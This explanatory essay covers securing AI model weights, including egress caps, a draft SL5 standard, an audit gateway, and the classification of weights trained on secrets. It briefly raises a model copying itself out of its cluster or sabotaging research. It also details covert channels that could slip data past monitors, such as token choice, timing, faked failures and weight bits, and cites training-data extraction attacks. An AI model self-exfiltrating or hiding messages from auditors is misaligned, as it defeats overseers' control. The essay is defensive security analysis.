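In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced limits on outbound data (egress limits) among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the other controls, most of which follow established practice. The company gave no figures for the limits, but it reported that setting them had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems.

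Anthropic relies on detection as well as delay. It expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very hard. That cap can be much higher than one that makes theft take decades. At 1 megabit a second, a thief gets about 11 gigabytes a day, or 1% of a one-terabyte model. If security staff notice and cut the link within a day, the thief has no more than that 1%, which is probably useless.

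Anthropic also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and the permission expires automatically. It designed these protections to stop criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and left attackers working for national governments and insiders recruited by a government out of scope.

In 2025 Anthropic described egress limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. In May 2026 it wrote in its safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments and run its own workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It plans to run models in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic put most of its effort into the workloads and did not build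 physical security to match, so the prototypes don't show that it could keep a determined spy out.

### The draft standard for the most capable attackers

RAND proposed a scale for this kind of protection in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five security levels, which RAND defines by the attackers a system could probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 adds cybercrime gangs and insiders. SL4 adds the routine operations of the world's most capable cyber powers, and SL5 adds their top-priority operations. (Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" belongs to a separate scale of the company's own.)

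A non-profit task force has begun to turn the highest security level, SL5, into requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from several leading AI companies contributed. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, mainly covers things such as buildings and special chips, which companies would have to start on years ahead to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

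The draft defines two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the *SL5 Network*, which has no connection to any outside network but may link several buildings in different cities by encrypted lines. The inner one surrounds each *Weight Enclave*, which holds the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers may try out unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

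Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. Anything too large to send under the cap, such as a copy of the weights for another enclave, has to travel on encrypted drives. To stay within the cap, researchers can process results inside the enclave and send out only a summary, or remove the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A powerful model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would then run.

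Encrypting the drives protects the weights if someone steals a drive in transit, but a thief who has copied a drive needs only the key, which is far too small for any cap on outgoing data to stop. The draft requires the chips in an enclave to store keys in dedicated hardware that the host computer can't access.

Imported data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it there for poisoned training examples and for *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. People review what the software flags, or a sample of it if there is too much. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

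The draft's rule on human review therefore covers data coming in. The American manual for defence contractors instead requires people to review every export and has scanners check imports. The difference makes sense for weights, which a person can't usefully read, but not for research notes. Even under the enclave's cap, a note would take only seconds to leave, so its protection depends on the outer air gap and on the people allowed inside. The task force does list AI research among the things it wants to protect, and it intends the draft to supplement existing government controls.

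Several questions that the draft leaves open bear directly on exports:

- It gives no figure for the cap, which each organisation would calculate from the size of its models and the attackers it expects.
- The cap assumes that weights are much larger than everything else that has to leave an enclave. Where that is false, the company needs some other control, which the draft doesn't specify.
- The task force doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.
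- It is unsure whether encrypted long-distance lines can withstand a state attacker. Training one model across several sites already looks difficult, because the sites would have to exchange large updates on drives, perhaps once a day.

The task force is also concerned that a model might try to copy itself out of the cluster or sabotage research. A hard cap on outgoing data should slow a model as much as it slows a human thief, but this version contains no measures specifically against misaligned models.

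### A gateway for an operator nobody trusts

An egress limit controls how much data leaves a cluster but not what the data contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would let an outsider check the contents later. The paper addresses a different problem from the company's, in which two countries agree to limit certain kinds of AI work and each wants to verify that the other's clusters do only what it has declared. The device then has to work even though the cluster's operator may be smuggling data and the auditor may be spying.

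The device, a *Secure Gateway Device*, sits on every connection between the cluster and the outside world. It handles outgoing data in the following steps:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's address information that a sender can choose freely, since an operator could use them to spell out a message. Some of these values have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. The operator and the auditor therefore each commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither of them controls the result.
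2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes signals hidden in their timing.
3. It calculates a *hash* of the contents, a short value that would change if the contents did, and sends the auditor only the hashes. A splitter on that cable gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are going with them.
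4. The operator stores the original data. The auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a secure facility that reruns the computation to see whether it produces the same output. The auditor never sees the data.

The auditor doesn't have to check every record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

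Fixing the schedule isn't enough, because the operator could still encode data in the number of packets sent. If the device releases a batch every 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link can carry up to about 625,000 small packets per batch. Choosing a number in that range conveys about 19 bits per batch, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. The proposal therefore fixes both the number and the order of packets for each connection.

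The largest leak that remains is in the model's own answers. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks among the likely ones at random. A dishonest operator could pick them to spell out a hidden message instead. Rerunning the computation with the same random numbers exposes most of this. But two runs can round their arithmetic slightly differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and the operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining leak at about 0.1 bits a token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that makes

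200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to send a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and developers have already released software that does this for large models.

An operator could also send data out by faking hardware failures and choosing where each one cuts off an answer. A cluster of that size has about 96 real failures a day, and each could convey about 13 bits, so this channel carries roughly 1,000 bits a day. Sending out the weights would take some 22 million years and the 50-kilobyte note more than a year, but an encryption key would take about six hours.

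Nobody has yet built the gateway, and it wouldn't cover every export. It doesn't remove data hidden in readings such as chip temperatures, so Cankaya and colleagues would rely on rules about what may leave to deal with those. It also assumes that guards have ruled out any other connection to the building. For a company worried about theft, the most important limit is that the check happens after the data has left, so it can't recover stolen weights, though it may deter a government that wants to keep a treaty alive.

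The 40 million bits a second also show why an egress limit suits a training cluster better than one that serves customers. The training cluster can run on 10 kilobits a second. A cluster that serves millions of people has to send out hundreds of millions of tokens a second, so a cap low enough to protect the weights would shut down the product. The SL5 draft avoids much of this conflict because it is mainly for companies whose models do research inside the network.

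### Why nobody can certify a file of weights

Someone who read one weight a second would need about 32,000 years to read a trillion, and would learn almost nothing. Training spreads information across many weights, and each weight contributes to many things, so a reviewer cannot find a sentence from the training data at one place in the file and delete it. Researchers can trace some of the information in a model to particular parts of it, but they cannot list everything it contains.

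American contractors must treat unreadable files as classified, but they can often send a program's source code instead. A model has no readable equivalent. The closest is its training data and training program, and exporting those would reveal more than exporting the weights.

The file can also carry data that has nothing to do with the model. If a malicious program changed the last bit of one weight in a thousand, it could hide a billion bits, or about 40,000 pages of text, and the model would probably work as well as before. The company could disrupt the message by altering the last bits of all the weights before export, but would then have to retest the model.

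Staff can still confirm that the file is in a format that can't run code, that it is the expected size, and that its hash matches the version they meant to send. They can also test the model with prompts before it leaves. These checks help show that staff have the right file and that the model behaves well in tests, but they don't show that the file contains no secrets.

For that reason, weights leave a cluster in one of two ways. The company can move them to a site with equal protection, as in the SL5 draft, where encrypted drives carry them from one enclave to another. The weights keep their label, so nobody has to judge what is in them, only whether the journey and the destination are secure enough. Or someone with the authority can release the weights without knowing everything they contain, as a company does when it publishes a model for anyone to download. It can base that decision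 on the training data, the model's test results and what the company stands to gain, but any backdoor an attacker has trained into the model goes out too.

Most companies sell access to the model over the internet instead of releasing its weights. They move the weights to well-guarded computers and send customers only the model's answers. This is much safer than publishing the weights, although the answers can still reveal some of what the model learned.

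### Do weights trained on secrets become secret?

The company's model was trained mostly on public text, so its weights, though a trade secret, are unlikely to contain state secrets. If a government trains a model on its own classified files, that model's weights are more likely to contain them.

By May 2026 the American military had reached agreements with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Associated Press, 2026). Using a model there doesn't put secrets into its weights. Summarising a Secret report, for example, leaves the weights unchanged, and staff can prove this by comparing hashes of the weights from before and after. The secrets are in the summary and in any record of the conversation.

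Training is different because it changes the weights. The Decoder, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the Pentagon is discussing secure environments where AI companies could train models on classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. The Pentagon intends to try the method on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the models would be separate versions for military use. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* calls the security risks of such training unique.

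The case for classifying the trained weights rests on *memorisation*, a model's ability to repeat passages of its training data word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some appeared in only one document in the training data. ChatGPT seldom repeated training data in response to ordinary questions, but in 2023 another team that included Carlini got it to output thousands of passages by telling it to repeat one word forever. So a model can pass many tests and still reveal secret training data when someone finds the right method.

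However, a model can't reproduce most of its training data. If a single Secret memo among a trillion words made the weights Secret, the government might restrict a useful model to protect a memo that nobody could extract from it. Models are also more likely to memorise passages that appear many times, so removing duplicates lowers the risk.

That doesn't eliminate the risk, though, and nobody can show which memos a given model has memorized. A model can also reveal a secret by combining facts from several documents or restating a conclusion in its own words. American rules already treat new material as classified if it restates classified information or generates it "in new form", which fairly describes what a language model does. Until someone finds a reliable way to show that the secrets are gone, the weights should therefore have the highest classification of anything in their training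 data, as they would anyway on a system high network.

That rule would be awkward even for people with clearances. Under Bell-LaPadula, a reader must hold every need-to-know category assigned to a file. If a ministry trained one model on the files of ten secret projects, only people cleared for all ten could use it safely, and there may be very few of them. The ministry could train a separate model for each project, but none of these models could connect one project's findings with another's.

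Adapters are a cheaper way to apply the same idea. The ministry could train one for each project and let only people cleared for that project load it. Staff could check the original model's hash to confirm that it was unchanged. But the secrets would then be in a file of perhaps 100 megabytes, which is so small that an egress limit would do little to stop it from leaving.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

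Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs American nuclear weapons, announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, for research such as how plutonium ages. Scientists at two other nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. Running o3 there required OpenAI to let a copy of the model's weights leave its own systems.

The laboratory didn't explain in its announcement how the weights arrived. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI staff brought them in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. Hand delivery can be fast. If the weights came to one terabyte and the journey took ten hours, the average transfer rate was about 220 megabits per second, some 22,000 times that of a 10-kilobit-per-second link.

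For OpenAI, this transfer was an export. The weights were among its most valuable secrets, and it had to worry about theft on the road and about who could copy the file at the other end. It didn't have to decide whether the weights could be made public, because they were going to a laboratory that guards nuclear secrets. Locked cases and armed guards suited this transfer because the weights would still be secret when they arrived and needed protection on the way.

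For Los Alamos, the same briefcases were an import. The laboratory had to consider whether the files could run malicious code and whether the model might have a backdoor, since scientists would rely on it for weapons research. Armed guards couldn't rule out either risk. Los Alamos had no reason to fear that bringing in OpenAI's weights would disclose nuclear secrets. It has not published what checks it made, and no check could have revealed everything that o3 had learned.

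The weights may have entered the classified network inside the Venado computer rather than in the briefcases. Vox reports that Venado was still running open research when the briefcases arrived and moved to the secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory had planned the move from the start, as it explained when it announced the agreement that January. The move cut off some unclassified research projects that had been using the machine.

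OpenAI kept its own copy of o3, so it doesn't need the weights back. It might still want records of where the model fails on weapons problems, to improve the next one. This time Los Alamos would be the exporter, and someone who understood the weapons would have to read the records before they left the classified network.
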